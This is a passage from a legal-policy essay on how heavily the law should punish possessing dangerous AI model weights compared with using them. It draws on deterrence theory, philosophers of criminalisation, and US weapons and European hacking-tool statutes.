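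The case for punishing possession as heavily as the harm is strongest when the model has been adapted for mass killing and its possessor knows what it does and has no authorised reason to have it. The case is weak for an ordinary open-weight model, even if it could help in a serious crime.

### Ten expected deaths and the legal maximum

The strongest argument for severe penalties is that possession can carry a high expected harm. If possessing a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, the expected toll is 10 deaths. Few people would object to the longest available sentence for someone who had killed 10 people, so a penalty based on expected harm would put possession at the legal maximum. The legislature would then have no heavier penalty for using the model in an attack.

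The table uses a hypothetical sentence of 20 years for each expected death, up to a maximum of 40 years. The probabilities at the later stages are also invented.

| Stage | Chance of 10,000 deaths | Expected deaths | Sentence by expected harm | Sentence with a 40-year maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 200 years | 40 years |
| Preparation | 1 in 20 | 500 | 10,000 years | 40 years |
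| Launching the attack | 1 in 2 | 5,000 | 100,000 years | 40 years |
| Successful attack | Certain | 10,000 | 200,000 years | 40 years |

The expected toll rises a thousandfold from possession to the successful attack while the sentence stays the same. Penalties bunch at the top because sentences have a limit and harm has almost none. This bunching also removes one of the usual ways to deter a failed attacker from trying again. Shavell points out that a first attempt can carry 5 years whether or not it succeeds, if causing harm on a second attempt carries 10. A legislature that has already used its maximum on possession cannot add those extra years.

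Adjusting for the chance of detection pushes even more sentences to the maximum. If police find only 2% of holders, the sentence has to be 50 times longer to compensate, so possession carries the 40-year maximum once the chance of the attack exceeds 1 in 250,000. No one can reliably estimate a probability that small, so possessing almost any model that could conceivably contribute to a mass killing would qualify for the maximum.

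The 1 in 1,000 may also be an average. Of 1,000 people who have the model, one may be certain to attack while the other 999 never will. Each then appears responsible for 10 expected deaths, although 999 of them are responsible for none, which raises a question of fairness as well as cost. Proof of further intent helps to separate the attacker from the rest. Shavell makes a similar point about a hunter who shoots his companion and claims that he was aiming at a deer. If the court learns that he stood to profit from the death and had planned it, it can infer that the shot was more dangerous than it looked. Similarly, messages in which a holder plans an attack are evidence that his own chance of attacking is far higher than 1 in 1,000.

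A deeper problem with the calculation is that it sets prison sentences by a rule that suits fines. A fine moves money from one person to another, so it can equal the harm while using up few of society's resources, whereas imprisonment uses up public money and years of someone's life. Shavell concludes that a prison sentence should be about the shortest that will deter most of the people who can be deterred. Greater harm justifies spending more to deter them, but not adding years that deter nobody.

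He illustrates this with three groups who might commit an act that does 100 units of harm, when the harshest possible punishment is a loss of 50 to the offender. One group gains 500 from the act, so society is better off if they go ahead. Another gains 40, and a punishment of 40 is just enough to stop them. The last group gains 70, and no available punishment will stop them. If the courts cannot tell the last two groups apart, the best punishment is either 40 or nothing, depending on how many people belong to each. Raising the punishment from 40 to 50 would not deter anyone else.

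For a dangerous model, the hospital's security team resembles the group that society wants to go ahead, curious hobbyists resemble the group that gains 40, and a determined plotter is in the group that gains 70. If 2 years in prison would persuade nearly all the hobbyists to delete the file, a 20-year sentence adds deterrence only if it would stop people whom 2 years would not. A plotter who hopes to make money from the attack might be one of them. To justify equal penalties on deterrence grounds, a legislature would need some reason to think there are many such people.

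### What can separate the steps under one maximum

Even if possession and mass killing carry the same maximum sentence, the expected penalty for killing can be higher, because detectives will work much harder to find a mass killer than someone who only possesses a dangerous model or tool. But that difference disappears for someone who expects the police to search his home.

When possession and causing a death carry the same 40-year maximum, different minimum sentences can restore some of the difference in punishment. A legislature might set a minimum of 1 year for possession and 25 for causing a death, and let judges choose within those ranges. If judges normally gave 3 years for possession, the 40-year maximum would matter only in unusual cases. But if the minimum for possession were also 25 years, judges would have little room to sentence someone who only had the file more lightly than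 someone who used it to kill.

Release terms can separate the two penalties further. If someone serving 40 years for possession could leave after 10, and someone serving 40 years for a killing had to stay for at least 30, going on to the attack would still add 20 years to the man's minimum time in prison. Both methods work only if he knows about them. News reports of a new law tend to give the maximum sentence, and someone deciding what to do before a police search is unlikely to look up the parole rules.

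### Arrest and seizure

A possession offence can also protect the hospital from a man whom no sentence would deter, because the police can arrest him, search his home and take the computer before he attacks. The sentence then serves to incapacitate him. Under Shavell's rule, the state should hold a person for as long as the harm he would probably do each year exceeds the yearly cost of imprisoning him.

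Taken alone, that rule could justify imprisoning a great many people. The United States spent about $24,000 a year on each prisoner in 2000. If we value a life at $10 million, a 1 in 400 chance of causing one death in a year would outweigh that cost, though this comparison leaves out the prisoner's own losses. In principle, the rule does not require the prisoner to have done anything. Shavell notes that requiring a harmful act provides evidence of how dangerous someone is and probably reduces the risk that the state will abuse its power. Requiring only possession of a widely available file provides little such evidence and does little to prevent abuse.

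Much of the danger may come from the model rather than the man. If he could do little without it, taking it away reduces the need to keep him in prison. How well this works depends on whether he can get another copy. If he spent months retraining a model and kept the only copy on one computer, seizing that computer could set him back by months. If he has an ordinary open-weight model, he can download it again on the day he is released. A longer sentence would delay that day, but by then the free models may be considerably more capable, though the hospital may also have better defences. Restricting his use of computers after release might prevent harm better than several more years in prison.

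Finding holders early matters more here than sentencing them severely. In the earlier example of 20 plotters, half carry out their attacks. If the police find one plotter in ten before he acts, they prevent one of the ten attacks on average. Finding two in ten would prevent two. Raising the sentence from 2 years to 20 would prevent no more attacks in the first two years, because the plotters who were caught would be in prison either way. Shavell makes the related point that if the state has to catch at least 20% of robbers to keep enough of them off the streets, it may not need such long sentences to deter the others.

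A modest penalty would therefore give the police most of the powers that a heavy one would. They can usually arrest someone or search his home if they reasonably suspect him of a crime, even one with a 2-year maximum sentence. Some countries reserve more intrusive methods, such as intercepting messages, for serious offences, so a very light penalty might deny investigators the evidence they need. A legislature could set the maximum just high enough for possession to count as serious, or write the necessary search and seizure powers into the act. If a search revealed plans for an attack, prosecutors could add a charge of preparation and seek a much longer sentence, with better evidence than possession alone.

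Giving police this power would still have drawbacks even with the shorter sentence. If 100,000 people have downloaded the banned file, the police have grounds to search any of them they can identify, and nearly all of the people they search were never going to attack a hospital.

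## Is it fair to punish someone who has harmed no one?

It can be fair to punish one of those 100,000 people before he has hurt anybody if he knew what the model could do and either planned a crime with it or put other people's lives at serious risk for no good reason. If the state has shown only that he had the file, a prison sentence is very hard to defend.

### Act, fault and proof

A criminal conviction normally requires proof that the defendant did something and did it with a guilty state of mind. Many possession offences exist only because someone might later use the item to do harm. Critics argue that such offences fit badly with these requirements and give judges no sound way to choose a sentence.

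One objection to punishing people for having a file is that possession is a status, which continues even while they sleep, and not something they do. In *In Defense of Criminal Possession* (2016), the legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe accepts that possession is a status, but argues that the law can punish it and still limit itself to acts and omissions. He compares the problem to vagrancy, which courts have refused to treat as a crime because being homeless and jobless is not something a person does. The objection is fairly weak when applied to someone who has a dangerous AI model, because he chose to download the file and could have deleted it.

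The question of fault is harder, because a possession law may require the holder to know what he has but not to have intended or even foreseen any harm. Some laws require even less. English courts convict people of possessing a prohibited gun even if they thought it was an antique. John Gardner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects to such laws because he thinks the criminal law should not ambush people who have no idea that they are about to break it. A hobbyist could download an ordinary model in March and learn in June that someone had found it could take over hospital networks. Unless the law gave him time to delete it, he would become a criminal without doing anything new.

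Possession offences also change what prosecutors have to prove. To convict the man of an attempt, they must show that he meant to attack the hospital and took a substantial step towards doing so. If possessing the file is itself the crime, they need to show neither. Husak, in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses* (1995), asks what requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt achieves if the state can make almost any conduct a crime.

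The missing facts then matter at sentencing. If possession carries up to ten years, the judge has to decide how dangerous the holder was, although the jury never had to decide whether he was planning anything. She may punish him for a plan that nobody proved, or give a plotter a hobbyist's sentence. Dubber (2001), in *Policing Possession*, discusses the American practice of letting the sentencing judge decide such facts instead of the jury, and traces it to a Supreme Court case about possessing a gun. The Court has since restricted the practice, but judges everywhere still lack a finding on intention when the offence does not mention it.

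The critics make exceptions for offences that require proof of further intent and for those that punish a holder who fails to keep a dangerous thing safe. If the hospital's own security team retrained a model for break-ins and left it on an open server, a court would be judging the team's failure to secure it, and could match the penalty to how careless they had been.

### Husak's five conditions

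Husak calls an offence "consummate" if the conduct harms someone every time, as murder and arson do. Almost no possession offences fit this definition. A common liberal principle allows the state to punish only conduct that wrongs and harms other people. Taken literally, it would rule out punishing even attempted murder. Adding "or risks harm" fixes this but makes the principle too broad, because nearly anything can raise a risk. For example, pupils who leave school early may be more likely to commit crimes later, but few people would want to prosecute them for leaving.

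Husak therefore proposes five further conditions. He offers them tentatively, and says that an offence could meet all five and still be unjustified.

1. **The final harm must be something the law could punish if a person caused it on purpose.** A ban meant to prevent attacks on hospitals passes. One meant to stop people becoming lazy through relying on AI would fail, since laziness is not a crime.
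2. **The offender must be highly culpable for that harm.** For attempts, the law usually requires that he meant to bring it about. Husak leaves open whether something less might do, but finds it hard to justify requiring no fault at all.
3. **The conduct must really increase the risk.** Husak wants evidence of this, and would let a defendant show that his own conduct added no risk.
4. **The conduct must not be too remote from the harm.** A man who orders a disguise for a robbery is more likely to commit one, but Husak thinks the order alone is too early a step to punish.
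5. **The offender must not have given up.** Someone who takes an illegal weapon in order to destroy it, or to hand it to the police, should not be guilty of possessing it.

The man who has only downloaded the model probably fails the conditions on culpability and remoteness. Once he has retrained it and mapped the hospital's network, he probably meets both. The evidence that Husak wants about risk would also be easy to misread. He points out that for drugs, the useful figure is the share of users who commit other crimes, but people often quote the share of criminals who use drugs. In the same way, suppose ten people attack hospitals in a year, all using the same downloadable model. If 100,000 people have the model, only one holder in 10,000 attacked a hospital.

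Husak does not want to abolish possession offences. He thinks possessing burglar's tools should be a crime, even though he doubts that owning a crowbar violates the neighbours' rights. The state may act because the tools raise the risk of a burglary, which would violate someone's rights.

### Dubber's charge

Dubber thinks possession offences have changed the purpose of criminal law. "Policing human threats is different from punishing persons," he writes, and he likens the American system to the regulation of hazardous waste. He argues that possession offences have taken over the role of the old vagrancy laws, which let the police remove people they thought undesirable. Possession offences are easy to detect and prove, carry much longer sentences than vagrancy did, and have mostly escaped constitutional challenge.

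By Dubber's count, New York law contained 153 possession offences. In 1998 they accounted for more than 100,000 arrests in the state and one in every five prison or jail sentences. Most of those sentences were for drugs. The figures do not show how many of the prisoners were otherwise harmless. A person sentenced for possession may also have done something plainly terrible that the charges do not name. In one of Dubber's own examples, Charles Apprendi fired several shots into the home of a black family in a white neighbourhood and was sentenced for three counts of possession.

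For AI, the worrying part of Dubber's argument is that a possession offence would let the police choose whom to search. Officers could not search everyone who had the same file, so they would have to choose on some other ground. That could be a good ground, such as a threat against a hospital, or a bad one, such as the holder's politics or nationality. The possession charge would look the same in court either way.

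### The choice between the file and the attack

The criminal law theorists Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch distinguish crimes defined by the harm that justifies banning them, such as murder, from crimes that are further removed from that harm. Possession is in the second group, because the download leads to the patient's death only if somebody then decides to attack, either the man himself or someone who gets the file from him.

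Punishing a man while he can still decide against causing harm treats him as if he had already decided to cause it. Husak gives the example of people who get drunk in a bar. Some will drive home, but many will call a taxi or find a sober friend, and a law against getting drunk in bars would punish them all. He objects that such a law treats people as less than responsible agents, because it ignores whether they would have taken precautions. Under current law, the drinker commits an offense only when he drives and so begins to endanger other people. A man who only has a model on his disk is in the same position as a drinker who has not yet driven.

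The objection is different when someone else would make the later choice. Baker's *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms* concerns conduct that is harmless except that it encourages an independent person to commit a crime. His example is passive begging, which some American policing theory says makes an area look unpoliced and so attracts serious criminals. Baker objects to punishing the beggar for what those criminals choose to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about shopkeepers. If knowing that a buyer might commit a crime were enough to make the seller guilty, anyone selling goods that people can misuse would have to risk prosecution or close.

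Husak also criticises William Bennett's 1989 plan for American drug policy, which called for severe punishment of casual users partly because their example might tempt others. Setting a bad example is a weak reason for severe punishment, but a hobbyist who puts a retrained model back online gives others the tool itself. This is a good reason to treat distributing a dangerous model as worse than keeping one, even though the harm from distribution also depends on someone else's later choice.

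### Why possession might itself be wrong

According to the Encyclopedia, Simester and von Hirsch argue that when the state convicts someone, it tells the public that he acted wrongly. If he did not, the state has defamed him, even if the conviction is useful. Anyone who wants to punish possession therefore has to explain what the holder did wrong before anyone was hurt.

One answer is that the offender has endangered people. Duff (2005), in *Criminalizing Endangerment*, distinguishes endangering people from attacking them. Someone who shoots at a person to injure him, or starts a fire to damage his property, is making an attack. Ferrante, in *Criminalizing Endangerment: A Comment*, says the distinction depends on whether the offender intends to cause harm or a risk of harm. People can do wrong without that intention, as a reckless driver does. On this view, a hobbyist who knowingly keeps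 a model that could help to kill thousands might be guilty of endangerment, while someone plotting to use it is preparing an attack, so it would be odd to give them the same sentence.

Consent matters too, because the possible victims never agreed to the risk. People accept some danger from bridges, medicine and cars, and Husak notes that judging whether such a risk is reasonable means weighing the interests of the person who takes it against those of the possible victims. The hospital's patients benefit from the roads that endanger them, since ambulances use them too, but they gain nothing when a stranger keeps a mass-killing tool at home. He may be sure that he would never use it, but they have only his word, and someone could steal it.

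The Encyclopedia considers a man who keeps a gun on his wall because he likes how it looks, and follows an argument by the philosopher Victor Tadros that he might have no valid complaint about being punished. He could easily have done without the gun. If the state excused everyone whose gun was safe, more people would keep guns in the mistaken belief that theirs were safe, and some of those mistakes would kill people. The argument depends on the effect of the ban as a whole, so it applies even though this man's gun endangers nobody.

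Both parts of that argument can fail for model weights. A clinic or programmer who gives up a useful general-purpose model loses far more than someone who gives up a wall ornament. And the ban saves lives only if it keeps the file away from people who would misuse it, which is doubtful once thousands of copies are in circulation. The argument applies much better to a model that someone has adapted to help make a biological weapon and that few people have. Even then, it shows only that the safe owner cannot complain about receiving some penalty, which may be much less than twenty years in prison.

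A few things may do harm even if nobody uses them. Husak suggests that illegally held radioactive material is harmful whatever the owner does with it, so possessing it might count as a consummate offence. Model weights differ because a file does nothing unless someone runs it. The closest case is a model built for mass killing, which almost nobody has an innocent private reason to keep.

### Luck and equal penalties

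If people are to blame only for what they control, a man who attacks a hospital deserves the same sentence whether or not the attack succeeds. *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck* cites Andrew Ashworth, and Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, for the view that outcomes should not count, and Duff, Gardner and Michael Moore for the opposing view.

The Encyclopedia gives a strong reply to the argument from control. Luck also affects whether a person gets the chance to commit a crime, and what sort of character he has when the chance comes. If he were blameless for anything that luck had influenced, he would be blameless for everything. Under a more modest definition, he controls an outcome if he has a reasonable chance of bringing it about or preventing it. A man who fires at someone from close range then controls whether his victim dies, so the argument no longer shows that the death is irrelevant.

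Simester takes a position in between. He rejects the argument from control, but still thinks a death should change only the name of the crime, not the length of the sentence. In his view, an attacker whose victim dies has committed a worse wrong, and the verdict should reflect that, but he is no more blameworthy than one whose attempt failed.

Even if this is right, it supports equal penalties only for someone who has already decided to attack. Suppose the man has set the model to attack the hospital at midnight and gone to bed, and the police seize his computer at eleven. He fully intends the harm and has nothing left to do. Anyone who thinks luck should not affect punishment has a good reason to sentence him as heavily as if the attack had worked. But a court could already convict him of an attempt, so his case does not support a twenty-year sentence for having the file.

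Husak warns that if the law ignored outcomes altogether, every offence would consist of either trying to cause harm or creating a risk. Limiting which risks the state could punish would then matter even more.

### Four ways to write the offence

Suppose the law bans AI models retrained to break into computer systems, and the police find one on the man's home computer. He might have saved it out of curiosity after seeing it on a forum, he might be a security researcher who tests hospital defences, or he might be planning an attack. Whether he is convicted depends on what the law requires the prosecution to prove. The penalties in the table are for someone without a licence and follow the earlier scale of 2 years for possession and 5 for preparation.

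| Design | Curious downloader | Security researcher | Planner | Penalty it could justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability: he had the file | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | A fine and loss of the file |
| Knowledge: he also knew what it could do | Guilty only if he knew | Guilty | Guilty | Up to 2 years |
| Further intent: he also meant to use it for a crime | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty, if prosecutors can prove the plan | About 5 years |
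| Knowledge, with a defence he must prove | Guilty if he knew, unless curiosity is a defence | Not guilty, if he can prove his work | Guilty, unless a false story convinces the court | Up to 2 years |

Strict liability is the simplest rule to enforce, but it convicts people who had no idea what they had. The Encyclopedia notes that this is easier to accept when the penalty is a fine on a company that broke a safety rule, since a fine does not ruin a life as prison can. On the same grounds, a small fine and an order to delete the file might be tolerable for someone who downloaded it out of curiosity. But someone planning harm would face the same fine, and it probably would not deter them.

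Requiring knowledge protects the downloader who never read the description, but not the researcher, who knows what the model can do. Courts would convict him of the same offence as the planner, so the sentence has to be fair for him too. Suppose that all 1,000 holders in the earlier example, 980 hobbyists and 20 plotters, know what they have and are convicted. With 2-year sentences, the hobbyists would serve 1,960 of the 2,000 years in prison. With 20-year sentences, they would serve 19,600 of the 20,000.

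Requiring further intent removes that problem and makes a longer sentence easier to justify, but it also lets some planners go free. If the police found messages or notes proving the plan for only 10 of the 20 plotters, the other 10 would be acquitted along with the hobbyists. The sentence should still be shorter than for an attempt, because a man who means to attack a hospital next month may still change his mind. A more serious plan could justify more than 5 years, for instance if he meant to kill thousands of people and had already gathered what he needed.

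If the accused has to prove a defence, a court may have to convict him even when it is unsure of his guilt. Suppose the court thinks he is equally likely to be a researcher or someone planning harm. If prosecutors have to prove that he intended harm, it must acquit him. If he has to show that his innocent explanation is more likely than not, it must convict him on the same evidence. A researcher with an employer can produce a contract, but one who works alone may have only his own notes, and someone planning harm could write similar ones. Since an innocent man could be convicted because he failed to prove his purpose, the sentence should be no longer than for knowing possession.

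Duff's wider theory, as the Encyclopedia describes it, offers some support for this design. He holds that committing an offence makes a person answerable to a court, and that a defence is that person's answer. It seems reasonable to ask someone to explain why he has a model retrained to break into hospitals, but much less reasonable to ask everyone with an ordinary coding model to explain why they have it. A legislature could also ask the accused only to point to some evidence of an innocent purpose, and then require prosecutors to disprove that purpose beyond reasonable doubt. That would protect the lone researcher far better and come close to requiring proof of further intent.

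A legislature could combine the two designs, setting 2 years for knowing possession and 5 for possession with further intent. But Husak notes that offences of this kind help prosecutors secure guilty pleas. Prosecutors could charge the lone researcher with the 5-year offence and offer to accept a plea to the lesser one. He might agree even though they could never have proved that he meant any harm. A larger gap between the two sentences would make the offer harder to refuse.

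## How do laws on weapons and hacking tools rank possession against use?

Most of these laws punish use more heavily than possession, but the gap varies widely. In the United States, someone who knowingly keeps smallpox virus without permission faces at least 25 years in prison, even if he never means to release it, and releasing it raises that minimum by only five years. In Britain, someone who obtains a hacking tool faces at most 2 years, and only if he had a computer crime in mind, while the worst attacks on computers can bring a life sentence. The gap varies mainly because almost nobody has a lawful use for smallpox, while many people need hacking tools for their jobs.

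### American penalties for five kinds of weapon

The table gives the penalties in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* and *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the US government's official texts of federal law. "Any term" means the statute sets no minimum and the judge chooses the number of years.

| Weapon | Possession | Use | Someone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological agents (18 U.S.C. 175 and 175b; 2332a for use) | Up to 5 years without a required registration; up to 10 for a restricted person, or for an unjustified type or quantity; any term or life if for use as a weapon | Any term or life | Death penalty, any term or life |
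| Smallpox virus (18 U.S.C. 175c) | 25 years to life | 30 years to life | Life |
| Chemical weapons (18 U.S.C. 229 and 229A) | A fine, any term, or both | A fine, any term, or both | Death penalty or life |
| Radiological devices (18 U.S.C. 2332h) | 25 years to life | 30 years to life | Life |
| Atomic weapons (42 U.S.C. 2122 and 2272) | 25 years to life | 30 years to life | Life |

Section 175 has no separate penalty for using a biological agent, so the entries for use come from section 2332a, a general law against using weapons of mass destruction. Section 2332a also overlaps with other rows. Congress removed its exclusion for chemical weapons in 2004, according to the amendment notes in GovInfo, so someone who attacks with one can now face life in prison even if nobody dies. The chemical weapons chapter taken alone is the clearest example of equal treatment, because possession and use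 carry the same penalty unless someone is killed.

Of the laws compared here, those on biological agents have the widest range of penalties for possession, and the maximum sentence for the same agent can vary from 5 years to life depending on who has it and why. A scientist who keeps a listed agent without the required registration faces up to 5 years. The maximum is 10 years for people in barred groups, such as fugitives or people with a serious criminal conviction, according to GovInfo. It is also 10 years for anyone with a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Someone who has the agent "for use as a weapon" can go to prison for life.

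Section 175 defines "for use as a weapon" to include possessing a biological agent for anything other than research, protection or another peaceful purpose, so prosecutors may not have to prove that the holder had planned an attack. Whether the life offence or the 10-year offence applies seems to depend on whether they can show what he wanted the agent for, or only that he had more of it than he could explain.

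### Why the gravest weapons carry a 25-year minimum

Anyone who knowingly possesses smallpox virus, a radiological device or an atomic weapon without government authority is guilty, whatever they plan to do with it. Congress wrote these penalties in 2004, applied them to portable anti-aircraft missiles as well, and explained why in findings that GovInfo prints beside the smallpox section. It found that private people and companies had "no legitimate reason" to have any of these things unless the government had explicitly authorised it. It also found that unauthorised possession markedly increased the chance that terrorists or hostile states would get them. On that reasoning, even a collector who would never hurt anyone is dangerous, because someone could steal the collection.

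The penalty for unlawfully possessing an atomic weapon used to depend on intent. Until 2004, the maximum was 10 years, rising to life only if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country. Congress still uses this two-level design for biological agents. For atomic weapons, the 2004 law replaced it with the 25-year minimum, regardless of intent. That law also added "knowingly" to the list of forbidden acts in GovInfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, so prosecutors have to prove less about the offender's purpose but, at least according to the wording, more about what the offender knew.

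The fault requirement for possessing something radioactive depends on what it is. Section 2332h bans possessing a device designed or intended to endanger life through radiation, and requires only knowledge. Ordinary radioactive material has lawful uses in hospitals and industry, so the next section in GovInfo, on nuclear terrorism, punishes possession only if it is unlawful and the person intends to kill, seriously injure or do substantial damage. An ordinary open-weight model is much more like radioactive material than like such a device.

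These penalties preserve only a little marginal deterrence. A holder who is sure that the police will catch him faces a minimum of 25 years if he stops at possession and 30 if he uses the weapon. If he discounts the future at 10% a year, as in the earlier example, the extra five years matter to him about 4% as much as the first 25. A judge could also give him life for possession alone, and then using the weapon would add nothing to his sentence. Mandatory life is a more definite increase, but it applies only if somebody dies, and a man who releases smallpox can't control whether that happens.

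An attempt carries the same penalty as the completed offence. Someone who tries to buy smallpox virus and receives a harmless vial from an undercover officer faces the same 25-year minimum as someone who obtained the real virus, and a failed attempt to release the virus is punished as a release. If any violation, including possession, results in a death, the sentence rises to life, even if the offender did not intend the death. Someone whose stored virus escaped and killed a neighbour would apparently face the same mandatory sentence as a murderer.

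Someone who only keeps smallpox faces at least 25 years in prison, while someone who attacks a town with a different biological agent faces no minimum sentence under section 2332a, even if people die. In theory, then, American law can punish possession of one weapon more heavily than a killing with another. Judges are unlikely to give a mass killer a short sentence, so the difference matters mainly for attacks that hurt few people or none.

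### Defining a weapon by its purpose

Most chemicals that can poison people also have ordinary uses, so Congress could not just ban them. Under CounselStack's *18 U.S.C. § 229F (Definitions)*, a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A drum of chemicals that a factory keeps for manufacturing is therefore not a chemical weapon, but the same drum is one if its holder plans to poison people with it. This approach allows a law to punish possession of a dual-use item without a list of banned items.

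A purpose test can also be too broad. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors had charged a Pennsylvania woman with possessing and using a chemical weapon after she put irritant chemicals on the car, letterbox and front door of her husband's lover, causing a minor burn. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction because it did not believe that Congress had meant a law written for a weapons treaty to cover a local assault. Similarly, if a law defined a "dangerous model" as any model whose owner intended an unlawful use, it might put a teenager who planned to cheat a ticket website in the same category as someone planning a massacre, unless it also required the intended harm to be serious.

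The chemical weapons chapter also exempts an otherwise blameless person who is trying to destroy or seize a weapon in an emergency, according to GovInfo. This partly meets Husak's condition that someone who takes an illegal weapon to hand it in should not be guilty of possessing it. The smallpox section has no such exemption, except for conduct under the authority of the health secretary.

### Hacking tools

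The law on hacking tools starts from the opposite assumption, that many holders have good reasons to possess them. The main treaty on the subject is the Budapest Convention of 2001, reproduced in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025). Article 6 requires member countries to criminalise possessing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for breaking into, intercepting or damaging computer systems or data, when the holder intends that someone will use it for such a crime. The article excludes tools for authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

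The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* describes how the drafters reached that wording. They wanted to stop a black market in tools before it supplied attackers, as a 1929 treaty had tried to do with counterfeiting equipment. They considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but prosecutors would have found an exclusively criminal purpose nearly impossible to prove. They also rejected covering every tool and relying on the owner's intent alone. The compromise tests both the tool and the owner's intent, and the drafters expected the test of the tool to exclude most dual-use programs before anyone had to consider intent.

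Someone who downloads an open-weight model would probably fall outside Article 6, whatever they intended, because the developer did not design the model primarily for hacking. If they then retrain it to break into computers, they have adapted it, and the article can apply. The article can also apply to a copy retrained by a hospital's security team, but the team has no criminal intent and is doing authorised testing.

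British law covers a wider range of tools. Section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, which *Computer misuse offences* sets out, covers obtaining "any article" with the intention of using it to commit a computer crime or help with one, even if the article was not designed for crime. If the man already intends to attack the hospital when he downloads an ordinary model, the download can be an offence. If he downloads it out of curiosity and forms the plan a month later, the download was not an offence under section 3A, and the section does not cover keeping the model. Retraining it for the attack would be an offence, because the section also covers adapting an article.

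Better Regulation's *Obtaining articles for purposes relating to computer misuse* shows that before May 2015, the offence of obtaining a hacking tool applied only to someone who planned to have it supplied to others. Parliament then extended the offence to people who obtain a tool to use themselves, but prosecutors must still prove what the person intended.

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who prepares certain computer offences by making, acquiring or passing on a program whose purpose is to commit them. Article 11 of the cybercrime convention that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024 closely follows the wording of the Budapest Convention, including the intent requirement and the exception for authorised testing.

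| Law | What the holder must intend | Maximum for the tool | Maximum for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | That someone will use it for a computer crime | Left to each country | Left to each country |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | To use it for a computer crime, or to have it supplied for one | 2 years | 2 years for unauthorised access; 10 for impairing a system; 14 or life for the gravest damage |
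| German Criminal Code, section 202c | To prepare a computer crime | 2 years | 3 years for unauthorised access to protected data; up to 10 for the most serious sabotage |
| UN cybercrime convention, Article 11 | That someone will use it for a computer crime | Left to each country | Left to each country |

The treaties do not settle whether possession or use should carry the heavier penalty. The Budapest Convention is much less strict than the smallpox law. It requires sanctions that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and include imprisonment, but it gives no figures, and it lets a country opt out of punishing possession altogether. Its list of attempts that countries must criminalise leaves out Article 6, which covers hacking tools, so a country need not punish someone who tries and fails to get one.

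Under Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, obtaining a tool for a simple break-in carries the same 2-year maximum as the break-in itself, but the penalties rise steeply for more serious offences. Breaking in with intent to commit a further crime carries up to 5 years, according to Mondaq's *computer misuse and hacking offences the law explained*. Impairing a system carries up to 10 years. The most serious offence is an unauthorised act that causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage to things like health services or the economy. It carries up to 14 years, or life if the act threatened national security or people's lives or health. This scale is close to the 2, 5, 12 and 20 years suggested earlier, and the man would still have a strong legal reason to stop after the download.

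In Britain, the man could receive a life sentence if his attack intentionally or recklessly created a significant risk that patients would die, even if doctors saved them all. The American weapons laws impose their mandatory life sentence only when someone dies. Britain's top penalty is closer to the view that luck should not affect punishment, but it applies only to people who have already acted against a computer system.

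### What security researchers objected to

Security researchers worried more about supply than possession. Section 3A also makes it a crime to supply a tool while believing that someone is likely to use it for a computer offence, even if the supplier does not want this. A researcher who publishes a program for testing passwords may well believe that some people downloading it are criminals. The supplier of an open-weight model that is useful for hacking is in the same position, on a larger scale.

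After lobbying from the industry, British prosecutors published guidance meant to separate criminal tools from dual-use ones. Possessing a program was not enough for a prosecution. According to Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008), prosecutors were told to ask whether the developer made the tool primarily, deliberately and solely for computer crime, whether it is widely sold through legitimate commercial channels, and whether many people have installed it and use it lawfully. They were also told to consider whether the author gave the tool to a closed list of vetted professionals or posted it openly, the Computer Crime Research Center reported.

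The question about commercial sale annoyed researchers because many of their tools are free. Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thought the guidance generally acceptable but objected to this test. A reader commenting on *Hacking tool guidance finally appears*, a post on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, called the test "mindbogglingly stupid". Being free does not make a program more suspicious, and criminals also sell their tools.

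Open-weight models would do badly on two of these questions, because their developers release them publicly and for free, but well on the others, because a popular model has many lawful users. The man's retrained copy would fail nearly all of them. A copy that a lone researcher had retrained to test his own defences would do just as badly, so only intent would distinguish the researcher from the man.

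In 2020 prosecutors updated their guidance with a list of public interest factors to weigh before charging anyone under the Act. The CyberUp Campaign, which wants to reform the Act, replied in *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) that only a change in the law could reassure people who defend computer systems. Guidance reduces the chance of a prosecution, but it does not make the conduct lawful, and prosecutors can rewrite it. In *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors*, the campaign was more positive about American guidance under which prosecutors should decline cases where the evidence shows good-faith security research. It welcomed the focus on the researcher's intentions, though that policy concerns unauthorised access and not the possession of tools.

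An IT security manager and a university teacher were among those who complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that section 202c made their ordinary work a crime. In 2009 the court declined to take up the complaints because it did not think the section covered their work. It held that the section applies only to programs written or altered with the aim of committing offences, not to every program that could be used for crime, and that this aim must be visible in the program or in how its maker presents it. Even someone who obtains real malware commits no offence if it is only for authorised testing, since he is not preparing a crime.

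The decision gave German researchers more certainty than the British guidance did, because it interpreted the offence itself, while the guidance only discouraged prosecutors from using it. The decision would probably protect someone who downloads a general-purpose model. But the phrase "altered with the aim of committing offences" is harder to apply to retraining. A hacking program may contain features that only a criminal would want, whereas model weights are a file of numbers, and the retraining data that would reveal the owner's aim may no longer exist.

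### Possessing information

Britain's *Terrorism Act 2000* punishes possession much more heavily than the law on hacking tools does, and it requires less proof of intent. Section 57 makes it an offence to have an article in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose. Section 58 covers information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing a terrorist act, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the holder had a terrorist purpose. Each offence carries up to 15 years in prison. Preparing an act of terrorism carries up to life under a separate 2006 law, so the penalties still rise with intent.

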